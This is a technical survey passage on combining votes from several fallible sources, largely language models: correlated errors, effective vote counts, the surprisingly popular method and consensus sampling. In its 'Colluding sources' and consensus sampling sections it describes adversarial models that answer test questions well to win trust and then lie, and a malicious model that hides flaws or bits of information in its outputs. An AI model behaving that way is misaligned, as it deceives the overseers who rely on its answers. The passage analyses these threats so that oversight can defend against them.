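When there are many voters, the majority is almost always right on the straightforward questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so the vote's accuracy can't exceed 70%. With 101 voters, the typical split is about 81 to 20 on both kinds of question, so a judge can't use the margin to tell whether the majority is right. A judge who treated the votes as independent would be nearly certain of the winning answer, which has only a 70% chance of being right.

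The sources in this example don't copy each other or communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the same point with the example of a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. It keeps the advisers apart, but they all read the same bank balance sheets and use the same theories. If the balance sheets are misleading, most of the advisers will be wrong together. Their votes are independent only once we hold fixed everything that influences all of them.

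Adding voters can reduce accuracy. If each source is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, a single source scores 70%, but a very large vote scores only 50%, because it gets every question in the second half wrong. So an average accuracy above one half is not enough for voting to work. The accuracy of a large vote depends on the share of questions on which most sources tend to be right.

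A judge that can't tell which questions mislead most of the sources doesn't know when to reverse the vote. It needs more information than the votes, such as each source's prediction of how the others will answer. The judge can sometimes use these predictions to identify a correct minority.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Real questions don't fall into two neat classes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a model in which questions vary continuously. For each question, source j has a hidden score

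Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ,

where U is a factor that all the sources share, such as how easy the question is, and ξⱼ is the source's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution. The source errs if its score falls below a threshold, which the model sets so that each source has accuracy α overall. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two sources' scores.

With very many sources the individual luck averages out, and only U matters. The majority is wrong whenever U is low enough to give each source a better-than-even chance of erring. That happens when √ρ · U is below the threshold, so the accuracy of an unlimited number of sources is

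Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) / √ρ ),

where Φ here is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Turkmen and colleagues prove that this is the limit for the best possible rule, as well as for majority voting, if the rule sees only the sources' answers.

| Accuracy of each source | Ceiling at ρ = 0.2 | Ceiling at ρ = 0.55 | Ceiling at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 63% | 61% |
| 80% | 97% | 87% | 83% |

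The model was fitted to twelve language models' answers to medical exam questions recast as true-or-false statements. The average correlation was 0.55, with about 0.7–0.8 between language models of the same family and 0.4–0.5 between families. The fitted model also reproduced how often several language models erred together, although it had not been fitted to match this directly. On film reviews, where the language models only had to tell praise from criticism, the average correlation was 0.90.

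The formula assumes that all sources are equally accurate and equally correlated. When they aren't, choosing them carefully can help. Turkmen and colleagues added models one at a time, each time choosing the one that contributed the most new information about the answer. On the medical questions, their best selection had five models and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the best group chosen by accuracy alone. The gain is small, and the method needs thousands of questions with known answers. A third method, which sought diversity more aggressively, did worse than both because it brought in weak models.

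### How much the errors of language models coincide

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues found a rate of about 60% on four-option questions. They also examined 349 models on a harder test, where most questions had ten options, and found a rate of 42%. Choosing randomly among the wrong options on that test would give about 13%.

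Another measure is the correlation r between two sources' errors, which leads to an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) r).

This is the number of independent sources whose average error rate would fluctuate as much as that of the n correlated ones. It can never exceed 1/r, however many sources vote. (r is smaller than the ρ of hidden scores. For two sources with 80% accuracy, ρ = 0.55 corresponds to r of about 0.33.)

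*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to a jury of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of a hundred people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models provided 2.2 effective votes. The jury was right 72% of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, instead of the predicted 99.99%.

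The weighting methods Kohli tried, including weights based on the models' true accuracies, closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's accuracy and the prediction. This is expected, since the log-odds rule is optimal only when errors are independent. Some of the gap may also come from the answer key, because a third of the items were those on which the hundred people disagreed most, and a model that sides with a large minority of them is not clearly wrong. But the jury also had only 2.0 effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two replies.

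More capable models seem to make more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared juries of models that had to pick the better of two replies. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges with 92% accuracy would have reached 98%. Ten judges built from five small open models had a lower correlation of 0.21, which made their ten votes equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

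Hossain and colleagues stress that the number of effective votes does not show which jury is the most accurate. Their jury of six leading models and five small ones had 3.8 effective votes, against 1.4 for the three leading models. It was less accurate than the three on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on the other (71.3% against 68.0%).

The number of effective votes affects how far an overseer should trust a comparison based on votes. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 questions, with ten votes per question, to test whether one set of replies was better than another. Treating the thousand votes as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of the samples, while treating each question as a single observation gave one in only 52%.

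#### Does voting beat the best source?

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small language models as judges of whether a student model had solved a problem correctly. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the student's reasoning, and a program determined the right verdict. The paper then formed all ten possible juries of three from the five most accurate judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, Phi-4. The standard error is about 0.12 points, with nearly 65,000 verdicts per judge, so the 0.06-point difference could easily be chance. The worst jury was right 88.82% of the time. If three judges this accurate had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. A jury also costs three times as much to run as a single judge.

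Other experiments found the same pattern or a worse one. On the Colombian law test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen had the correct answer. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) formed all 4,060 groups of three from thirty models. In every group, another member was right on some questions that the best member got wrong, yet the majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of the groups.

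The best member is a demanding standard, though, because an overseer needs an answer key to identify it. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of groups. For an overseer who can't rank the sources, the relevant comparison is with an average member, and the vote does much better by that standard. Hossain and colleagues tested a mixed jury of eleven in which the average member was right 78% of the time and the vote was right 91.5% of the time. Voting is therefore a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad source by accident, but a poor way to do better than the best source.

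#### Choosing sources that fail differently

The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies makes their errors less correlated. Turkmen and colleagues found lower correlations between model families than within them. But in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading and small models was only 0.07. Differences in ability may therefore matter more than differences in origin, but relying on them has the drawback of adding weaker sources.

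Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to judge whether models are independent without an answer key. They collected replies from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how much more two models' replies could be compressed together than separately. A large saving means the two texts share patterns. They then compared each pair's saving with how often the pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, after correcting for chance.

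Pairs whose texts had the least in common shared about half as many errors, on this corrected scale, as pairs whose texts had the most in common (0.086 against 0.167). Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. The association between textual overlap and shared errors is modest, and even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. But measuring the overlap could help an overseer choose among models before anyone has marked their answers.

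### Colluding sources

So far the voters have been fallible but honest. Suppose 80 honest voters are each right with probability 0.6 and err independently. On average, 48 vote for the right answer and 32 for the wrong one, and the majority is right about 97% of the time. If eight adversarial sources join them and always vote for the wrong answer, the vote is right about 82% of the time. With 16 adversaries, the expected margin falls from 16 votes to zero, and the vote is about as good as a coin flip. With 24, it is right only about 18% of the time.

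The adversaries therefore need to be only one sixth of all voters. In general, they cancel the honest margin when their share of all voters reaches

(2p − 1) / 2p,

where p is the accuracy of the honest voters. At p = 0.8 the share is 37.5%, and at p = 0.51 it is just 2%. Weak sources leave a small margin, and a small margin is cheap to overturn. Shared errors make this easier still, because there are already questions on which most of the honest voters are wrong.

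Log-odds weights work against an adversary that lies on every question, because the judge can detect the lying with the answer key and reverse its votes. But an adversary can earn a large weight by answering the test questions correctly, then lie when it matters. One that is right on 99% of the test questions gets a weight of 4.6, while an honest source with 60% accuracy gets 0.41. Two such adversaries can outweigh the expected margin of all 80 honest voters, which is 16 × 0.41, or about 6.5.

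Counting votes also assumes that nobody can add voters at will. If copies of one model share a hidden objective, running a thousand of them would give a single adversary a thousand votes.

### Abstaining when too few models agree

A judge that may decline to answer can also protect itself by accepting only outputs that several models could plausibly have produced. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm for doing this, with a proven guarantee. The algorithm is meant for harms that no inspector could find by reading an output, such as a well-hidden security flaw in a program. Long outputs almost never match word for word, so the algorithm compares the probabilities that the models assign to an output instead of counting identical answers.

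The overseer has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which, and chooses a number of attempts R. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Ask every model how probable it was to produce that output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures, divided by the average of all k.

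If all R attempts fail, the algorithm abstains.

The algorithm rarely accepts an output that only one model is likely to produce. For example, a sound program might have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 under two safe models and 0.1 under an adversarial one. The two lowest probabilities average 0.15 and all three average 0.2, so if the algorithm draws this program, it accepts it 75% of the time. A program with a hidden flaw might have probability 0.8 under the adversarial model and 0.001 under each safe one. The two lowest then average 0.001 and all three average about 0.27, so if the algorithm draws this program, it accepts it only about 0.4% of the time.

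Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds whatever the remaining models do, and nobody has to define in advance which outputs are unsafe. They also limit an adversarial model to passing log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information through the output, or about 4.4 bits for R = 20.

The algorithm often abstains, giving no answer. How often depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is 1 if they assign the same probabilities to every output and 0 if they never produce the same one. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R. That is 12% for 20 attempts and 1% for 44, but the additional attempts also loosen the limit on risk. For long texts, the overlap between ordinary language models may be tiny, and the algorithm would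 then abstain nearly every time. It also rejects an excellent answer that only one model could have found. Kalai and colleagues accept this because that model could be the malicious one.

The guarantee covers a single prompt, so risk can build up over repeated use, and the overseer needs access to the models' true output probabilities. More importantly for weak sources, the guaranteed limit on risk is a multiple of the safest models' risk, so it is never lower than theirs. If each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of planting a flaw, the risk over 20 attempts stays below one in 50,000. But if each honest model is wrong 40% of the time, the limit reaches 120% after three attempts, which rules out nothing. When the models share a misconception, they all assign it a high probability, so the algorithm accepts it as readily as the truth.

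## Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted

If most sources make the same mistake, a judge who sees only their votes will make it too. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, therefore ask each source for one more thing, a prediction of how the others will answer. For a yes-or-no question, the method has three steps:

1. Ask every respondent for an answer.
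2. Ask every respondent what percentage of the others will say yes.
3. Compare the actual share of yes answers with the average prediction. Accept "yes" if the actual share is higher and "no" if it is lower.

The accepted answer is the surprisingly popular one. It is often the majority's answer, but it doesn't have to be.

Take the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose, as an illustration, that 65% of respondents say yes, and that on average they predict 80% will say yes. The 35% who say no have heard of Harrisburg but realise that many others haven't, so they predict 70%. The average prediction is

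0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5%.

Only 65% said yes, so "no" got 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 23.5%. The judge therefore accepts "no", which is correct. The judge can do this without an answer key, a record of the respondents' past accuracy or any knowledge of Pennsylvania.

### Why the surprise points to the truth

The proof uses two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it isn't. Respondents don't know which world they live in, but they have a sense of how people would answer in each. The illustrative figures fit respondents who follow Bayes' rule and think that 65% would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and about 91% if it were. Yes-voters are then about 57% sure of their answer and no-voters about 81% sure of theirs. Anyone who is unsure predicts a "yes" share between 65% and 91%. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual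 share is 65%, the bottom of this range, so the average prediction has to be higher and "no" wins. If Philadelphia were the capital, 91% would say yes, the average prediction would be about 79%, and "yes" would win.

In general, let v be the share of respondents who vote for the correct answer, and w the share who would vote for it if it were false. Bayes' rule gives

v / w = (odds of the answer according to those who vote for it) / (prior odds of the answer).

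People who vote for an answer think it more likely than people who don't. They must therefore also think it more likely than it seemed before anyone had private evidence, so v is larger than w. A respondent who gives the correct answer a probability of q predicts that its share will be

qv + (1 − q)w,

which is less than v unless q is 1. So if anyone is uncertain, the average prediction is below v, and the correct answer is more popular than predicted.

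Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence levels alone can never identify the correct answer, even with infinitely many ideal respondents. Their example uses two model questions, and the second is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes-voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
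| No-voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that uses only the first three rows must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Respondents report their answers and predictions honestly.
- They start from the same prior beliefs and know how common each answer would be in each world.
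- Once we fix which answer is correct, each respondent's private evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- There are enough respondents for the observed shares to settle down.

The independence assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Philadelphia's fame misleads many respondents at once, which would ruin a majority vote, but it doesn't harm this method as long as respondents allow for its effect on others. The method depends much more on the assumption that respondents know how people would answer in each world.

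Small departures from the model matter little. If respondents ignore the world they think less likely, yes-voters in the example predict 91% and no-voters 65%, for an average of 82%, and "no" still wins. Respondents who find the prediction too hard may say 50%. This moves the result toward the majority's answer, and if everyone did it, the method would become a majority vote.

With more than two options, several answers can exceed their predicted shares, so Prelec and colleagues use a different score for each option k:

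Vₖ = vₖ × Σᵢ (mₖᵢ / mᵢₖ),

where vₖ is the share who vote for k, and mₖᵢ is the average share that those voters predict for option i. The option with the highest score wins, provided that people who vote for an option give it a higher probability than people who vote for anything else. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" scores 0.65 × (1 + 0.20/0.70) = 0.84 and "no" scores 0.35 × (1 + 0.70/0.20) = 1.58.

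This method identifies the best answer given the respondents' evidence. If that evidence is misleading, the answer may still be wrong.

### Experiments with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of question. Three groups (51 business students at MIT, 32 Princeton students and 33 people from the MIT community) judged 50 true-or-false statements, each naming a city as the capital of its state. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 39 people answered 80 true-or-false trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether each of 80 photographed skin lesions was malignant. Twenty art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks, and the researchers scored whether each group placed a work above or below $30,000.

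Across all 490 items, counting each group's questions separately, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items for which respondents also stated their confidence, it led to 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. Its answers also agreed best with the truth in every study, after correction for chance agreement.

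The art study shows how the method can correct a shared bias. Respondents knew that expensive works are rare, so they were reluctant to call any given work expensive. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Respondents expected few votes for a high price, so a high price needed only about 25% of the votes to be more popular than predicted.

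The method made 48% fewer errors than majority vote on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia. For 81% of the trivia questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of questions in the other studies. When predictions are that close to an even split, the method rarely disagrees with the majority.

The choice of questions probably also made the gains larger than they would be on an ordinary quiz. Each statement about a capital named the state's largest city, which is a tempting wrong answer in most states. The researchers chose the trivia questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. These questions are good for testing whether the method can correct a mistaken majority, but they don't show how often a majority would need correcting.

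Later tests asked people to predict events, where it is less clear that anyone knows the answer. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three preregistered studies, meaning they fixed their main analyses in advance.

| Events | Respondents | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | Psychology students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
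| 216 American football games | Top fifth of the students on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US elections | Online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US elections | Workers who called themselves experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 US elections | High scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method did better than majority vote among people who had demonstrated their knowledge, and worse among students in general and self-described experts. All these differences were small. Among the students who did well on the football quiz, the advantage was two and a half games out of 216, with a tie counting as half. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat both methods in all three studies. Rutchick and colleagues also describe an earlier study of football predictions in which majority vote did better than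 the surprisingly popular method, even among self-described experts.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers asked 720 people on Mechanical Turk to compare four countries by population, four films by earnings or four paintings by price. Predicting the popularity of all 24 possible rankings would be too much work, so in the most detailed version each person gave one ranking and guessed which ranking would be most common. The researchers then applied the method to each pair of items separately. People's own choices of the top item were about as inaccurate as random guessing, and so were their predictions of the most popular choice. But combining the two identified the top item much more often, and did better than six standard voting rules given three times as many votes. The combination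 did require some questions with known answers, and the researchers used fifteen to choose the numbers that turned people's rankings into percentages.

Related methods use predictions in other ways. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, asked forecasters to predict each other's forecasts, and their algorithm outperformed its competitors on 500 yes-or-no problems. (A later section covers forecasts.)

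### When no minority knows better

The method can do worse than majority vote if nobody has private knowledge. In the ideal model, respondents without such knowledge would vote the same way whichever answer was correct and would predict the vote exactly, so no answer would be more popular than predicted. Real people mispredict each other's votes, and the method treats those errors as evidence about the correct answer.

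Suppose everyone has read that the favourite has a 60% chance of winning a football game. Most respondents (80%) pick the favourite, and the other 20% pick the underdog on a hunch. On average, respondents predict that 85% will pick the favourite. The underdog's 20% share is higher than the predicted 15%, so the method chooses the underdog. Over many such games, the method is right 40% of the time, while a majority vote is right 60% of the time. This may partly explain the poor results on the students' football predictions, where even the majority was barely better than chance.

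A misinformed minority can look like an informed one. If 10% of respondents believe a false rumour and the average prediction is that 5% will, the rumour is surprisingly popular. The judge would need a reason to think people who hold an unusual view tend to hold it because they know more.

Adversarial sources can also exploit the predictions. Suppose a hundred honest people answer the Philadelphia question as before, and an adversary wants the judge to accept "yes". It could do this by adding twelve sources that vote yes and predict that nobody else will. They would raise the yes share to 68.8% and lower the average predicted yes share to 68.3%. If the added sources instead predicted 80%, like the honest yes-voters, the adversary would need 58. Prelec and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest rewarding accurate predictions through the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule covered in the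 next section.

### Computing the predictions from past answers

A classifier only sorts inputs into categories, so it cannot be asked how other programs will answer. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019), an early adaptation of the method to classifiers, trains additional models to recognise when a minority answer should count as surprising.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Beyond Majority Voting* without asking the models for predictions. They give several models the same large set of questions and count how often each pair agrees. If model 2 has answered "A" on 80% of the questions where model 1 answered "A", then a new "A" from model 1 predicts with 80% probability that model 2 will also answer "A". For each option, the judge averages these predictions over all pairs of models to get an expected number of votes. The surprisingly popular answer is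 the one whose actual votes exceed this number by the most.

Before doing this, Ai and colleagues shuffle the answer labels at random, so that the correct option is equally likely to be A or B. With two options, and models that have no preference for either label, the calculation then simplifies to a weighted vote. Let cⱼ be model j's average agreement with the other models, rescaled so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Collecting the terms for each model gives it a weight proportional to

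1 − cⱼ.

The method gives a model less weight the more it agrees with the others. If the models make mistakes independently and do better than chance, the most accurate ones agree with the others most, so they get the least weight.

Ai and colleagues propose reversing this with a variant called Inverse Surprising Popularity. For each model, it computes the predictions that would have followed from a different answer. With two options, this changes the weight to 1 + cⱼ, which favours models that agree with the others.

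The paper illustrates the difference with four models answering a two-option question. Two are always right and two are guessing. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied two to two. The reliable models always agree with each other, so the original method gives each of them a weight of 2/3, compared with 1 for each guesser, and picks the wrong answer. The inverse variant gives each reliable model a weight of 4/3 and each guesser 1, and picks the right answer. Across all cases, the original method is right 75% of the time, majority vote 87.5% and the inverse variant 100%.

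#### The theorem

The paper's main theorem compares the three rules by how far the correct answer's votes exceed a baseline. For majority vote, the baseline is an equal share of the votes, and for the other two rules it is the predicted number. Suppose there are N models and K options, each model's accuracy xᵢ is at least 1/K, and the models err independently. Then the expected lead under majority vote exceeds the expected lead under the surprisingly popular method by

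Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Kxᵢ − 1)(Kxⱼ − 1)² / ((N − 1) K (K − 1)²),

which is never negative. The inverse variant has a larger expected lead than majority vote, by this same quantity divided by K − 1.

A larger expected lead does not always mean higher accuracy. For five independent models that are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions, the expected leads are 0.96 votes for the original method, 1.5 for majority vote and 2.04 for the inverse variant. But all three rules choose the same answer to every question, because each rule gives equal weight to independent models that are equally accurate.

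The rules can perform differently when the sources vary in accuracy. Ai and colleagues simulated four independent sources with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With two options, the surprisingly popular method was right 79.94% of the time, majority vote 85.13% and the inverse variant 90.48%. The weights above explain these results. None of the rules can overturn a three-to-one majority among these sources, so they differ only in how they break ties. Majority vote breaks ties at random, the inverse variant usually picks the more accurate pair's answer, and the surprisingly popular method picks the opposite answer to the inverse variant. The best single source was right 90.34% of the time, almost as often as the inverse variant. With ten options, the surprisingly popular method, majority vote and the inverse variant were much closer, at 94.40%, 95.54% and 96.49% respectively.

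The theorem's ranking can reverse if some sources are copies of each other. Suppose two of four models are copies with 60% accuracy, and the other two are independent with 80% accuracy. The copies always agree, so the inverse variant gives them more weight and sides with them in every tie. It is right 60% of the time. Majority vote is right about 72% of the time. The original method, which gives the copies less weight because they always agree, is right about 83% of the time. Models may agree because they are accurate or because they are copies, and past answers alone may not show which.

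#### Results with real models

Ai and colleagues also developed two methods that estimate each model's accuracy without an answer key and then use the log-odds weights from the previous section. OW-L finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of models agrees. OW-I uses the inverse variant's answers as a provisional answer key and scores each model against it.

The experiments tested GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, four models from different families. The models picked the better of two replies from UltraFeedback, answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, and used records from ARMMAN, an Indian charity, to predict whether a mother would listen to the next recorded health message. The table also includes the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for estimating sources' error rates from their answers.

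| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular | 72.25% | 88.26% | 84.60% |
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.08% | 90.10% | 85.49% |
| Inverse variant | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| OW-L and OW-I | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

The new methods beat majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Replacing some of the strong models with weaker ones from the same families gave 16 possible groups per dataset, 48 in all, and the inverse variant beat majority vote in 46 of them. It also did so in all 18 groups with a strong and a weak model from each of two families, so models from the same family were not similar enough to cause the problem with copies.

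The largest relative gain came on 13,886 hard MMLU questions, on which at least two of the four strong models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority vote was right on 17.23% of them, the inverse variant on 18.66%, and OW-L and OW-I on 24.79%. This subset accounts for about nine-tenths of OW-L's net gain over majority vote on MMLU. But even the best result is no better than guessing among four options, and identifying these questions required the answer key. The methods reduce the damage from shared errors but do not give a judge a reliable answer where those errors occur.

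### What the shuffling removes

Ai and colleagues suggest that the original method does poorly because language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds. But the result may be due more to how the researchers compute the predictions. People who predict the vote on Philadelphia use their knowledge of that question, including how tempting "yes" is, so even those who say no expect most others to say yes. The researchers instead base the predictions on average agreement over thousands of shuffled questions, which leaves out this knowledge.

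Suppose 65% of a large group of equally accurate models say yes to the Philadelphia question, and that any two of them agree on 70% of all questions. Each yes answer then yields a prediction of 70% yes, and each no answer a prediction of 30%. The average is

0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 30% = 56%.

The actual share of 65% is higher than predicted, so "yes" is surprisingly popular and the method selects the wrong answer. When there are two options and the models are interchangeable, the predicted share always falls between 50% and the actual share. The majority's answer is therefore always more popular than predicted, and the method never selects the minority's answer, even when the minority is informed.

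Shuffling does no harm in the theorem's setting because that setting has no misleading questions. The basic version assumes that errors are independent across all the questions. An extension allows some questions to be harder than others, but still assumes that every model does at least as well as chance on each one. Neither version covers a question like Philadelphia, which most sources get wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the proof by Prelec and colleagues, and it leaves open whether predictions made with knowledge of the question would help language models.

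The results on real data don't follow the theorem's ranking closely either. The original method lost to majority vote in all 16 groups on MMLU and in 12 of 16 on ARMMAN, but won in 15 of 16 on UltraFeedback. In most of the UltraFeedback groups, its accuracy was within about a tenth of a point of the inverse variant's. The theory implies that the two rules settle ties in opposite directions, so one should have gained roughly what the other lost.

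One possible explanation is that shuffling can't remove a model's preference for a label. On the ARMMAN questions, GPT-3.5 chose option A 76% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B only 21%, and Ai and colleagues saw similar biases in weaker models on the other datasets. Both versions of the method subtract the votes a label usually gets, which partly corrects for such a preference, while majority vote does not correct for it.

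### Asking models to predict other models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested the version that Ai and colleagues left out. They asked five open models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, to answer yes-or-no questions and estimate what percentage of language models would answer yes. The questions covered reading and general facts (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense), future events, and expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam). Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings.

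The method produced no consistent gain, either within one model's repeated answers or across all five models. At the higher randomness setting, the surprisingly popular answer was more accurate than the majority's in nine of the 19 reported combinations of a single model and a question set, less accurate in nine and equally accurate in one. No set had more than 100 questions, so most of the confidence intervals are at least about 20 points wide, and there could still be a moderate benefit.

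The method's failure within a single model is not surprising, because repeated answers from one model all draw on the same knowledge, and the minority answers are more likely to be random variation than signs of expertise. A group of different models could include a better-informed minority, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no reliable sign of one. The models predicted each other's votes well, and much better than they judged whether their own answers were right, but accurate predictions don't help if the models in the minority know no more than the rest.

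The models also share tendencies unrelated to knowledge. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed the models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, the choices of some pairs of models had correlations of up to 0.35.

On the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the surprisingly popular answer was right only about 20% of the time, and its opposite was right 80% of the time. The paper describes this in one place as a signal that points away from the truth and in another as a large gain. Both could be accurate, because the baseline accuracy it reports was only 5.7%. The creators of Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had failed to answer, which makes below-chance scores on its yes-or-no questions likely. An overseer who knew about this selection could do better than either method by reversing the majority's answer, but that would not be a reliable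 approach for questions chosen in another way.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the predictions. If a model predicts near-unanimous agreement on a kind of question where models often make the same mistakes, the overseer could treat this as a warning and look up the answer or ask a person.

There is some evidence that a related idea works within a single model. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapts the principle to the probabilities that a model assigns to text, without voting or predictions about others. For GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, choosing the "surprisingly likely" response raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The gain was up to 70 points on some categories of question, but in other cases the response was no more accurate than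 the standard choice, or was less accurate. Both models are old and weak by current standards, and TruthfulQA, like the state capitals, favours a method that discounts the obvious answer.

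## Scoring sources against one another without an answer key

The log-odds rule for weighting votes requires each source's accuracy, which an overseer could measure with an answer key. Without one, the overseer can still count how often the sources agree. If the sources err independently, these counts determine each source's accuracy, except for one ambiguity that more counting can't resolve.

### Accuracy from agreement rates

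Suppose three sources answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions, and half of the correct answers are yes. Source i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is true. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ).

Let eᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1 be the source's edge, which is 0 for a guesser, 1 for a source that is always right and −1 for one that is always wrong. The equation then simplifies to

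2aᵢⱼ − 1 = eᵢeⱼ.

Two sources give one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. Three sources give three equations with three unknowns. For example, suppose A and B agree on 62% of the questions, A and C on 56%, and B and C on 54%. The products of their edges are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, so

e_A² = (0.24 × 0.12) / 0.08 = 0.36.

If A's edge is 0.6, then B's is 0.4 and C's is 0.2, and their accuracies are 80%, 70% and 60%. But A's edge could also be −0.6, which makes the accuracies 20%, 30% and 40%. Both solutions fit the data perfectly, because reversing every source's answers would leave the agreement rates unchanged.

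The overseer needs more information to choose between the two solutions. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) assumes that more than half of the sources do better than chance. A very short answer key also works. If A's accuracy is either 80% or 20%, ten questions with known answers will almost always show which.

Knowing how common each answer is can also help. If 80% of the correct answers are yes, a source with 80% accuracy says yes 68% of the time and a source with 20% accuracy says yes 32% of the time. If only half the correct answers are yes, both sources say yes half the time, so their yes rates no longer distinguish them. Logical relations between questions also provide evidence, because a source that accepts two incompatible statements must be wrong about at least one. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017)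 includes these relations in its calculation.

The estimates require many questions when some sources are weak. With 2,500 questions, each agreement rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. If B and C happened to agree on 53% of questions instead of 54%, the estimate of A's accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%.

### Dawid and Skene's method

Many questions have more than two options, and a source may be better at recognising some correct answers than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for such cases. They had medical records in mind, where several observers may record different things about a patient and nobody knows which is true. The method works as follows:

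1. Choose a provisional answer to every question, such as the majority's.
2. Treat the provisional answers as an answer key. For each source, estimate how often it gives each answer when a particular option is correct. Also estimate how common each correct answer is.
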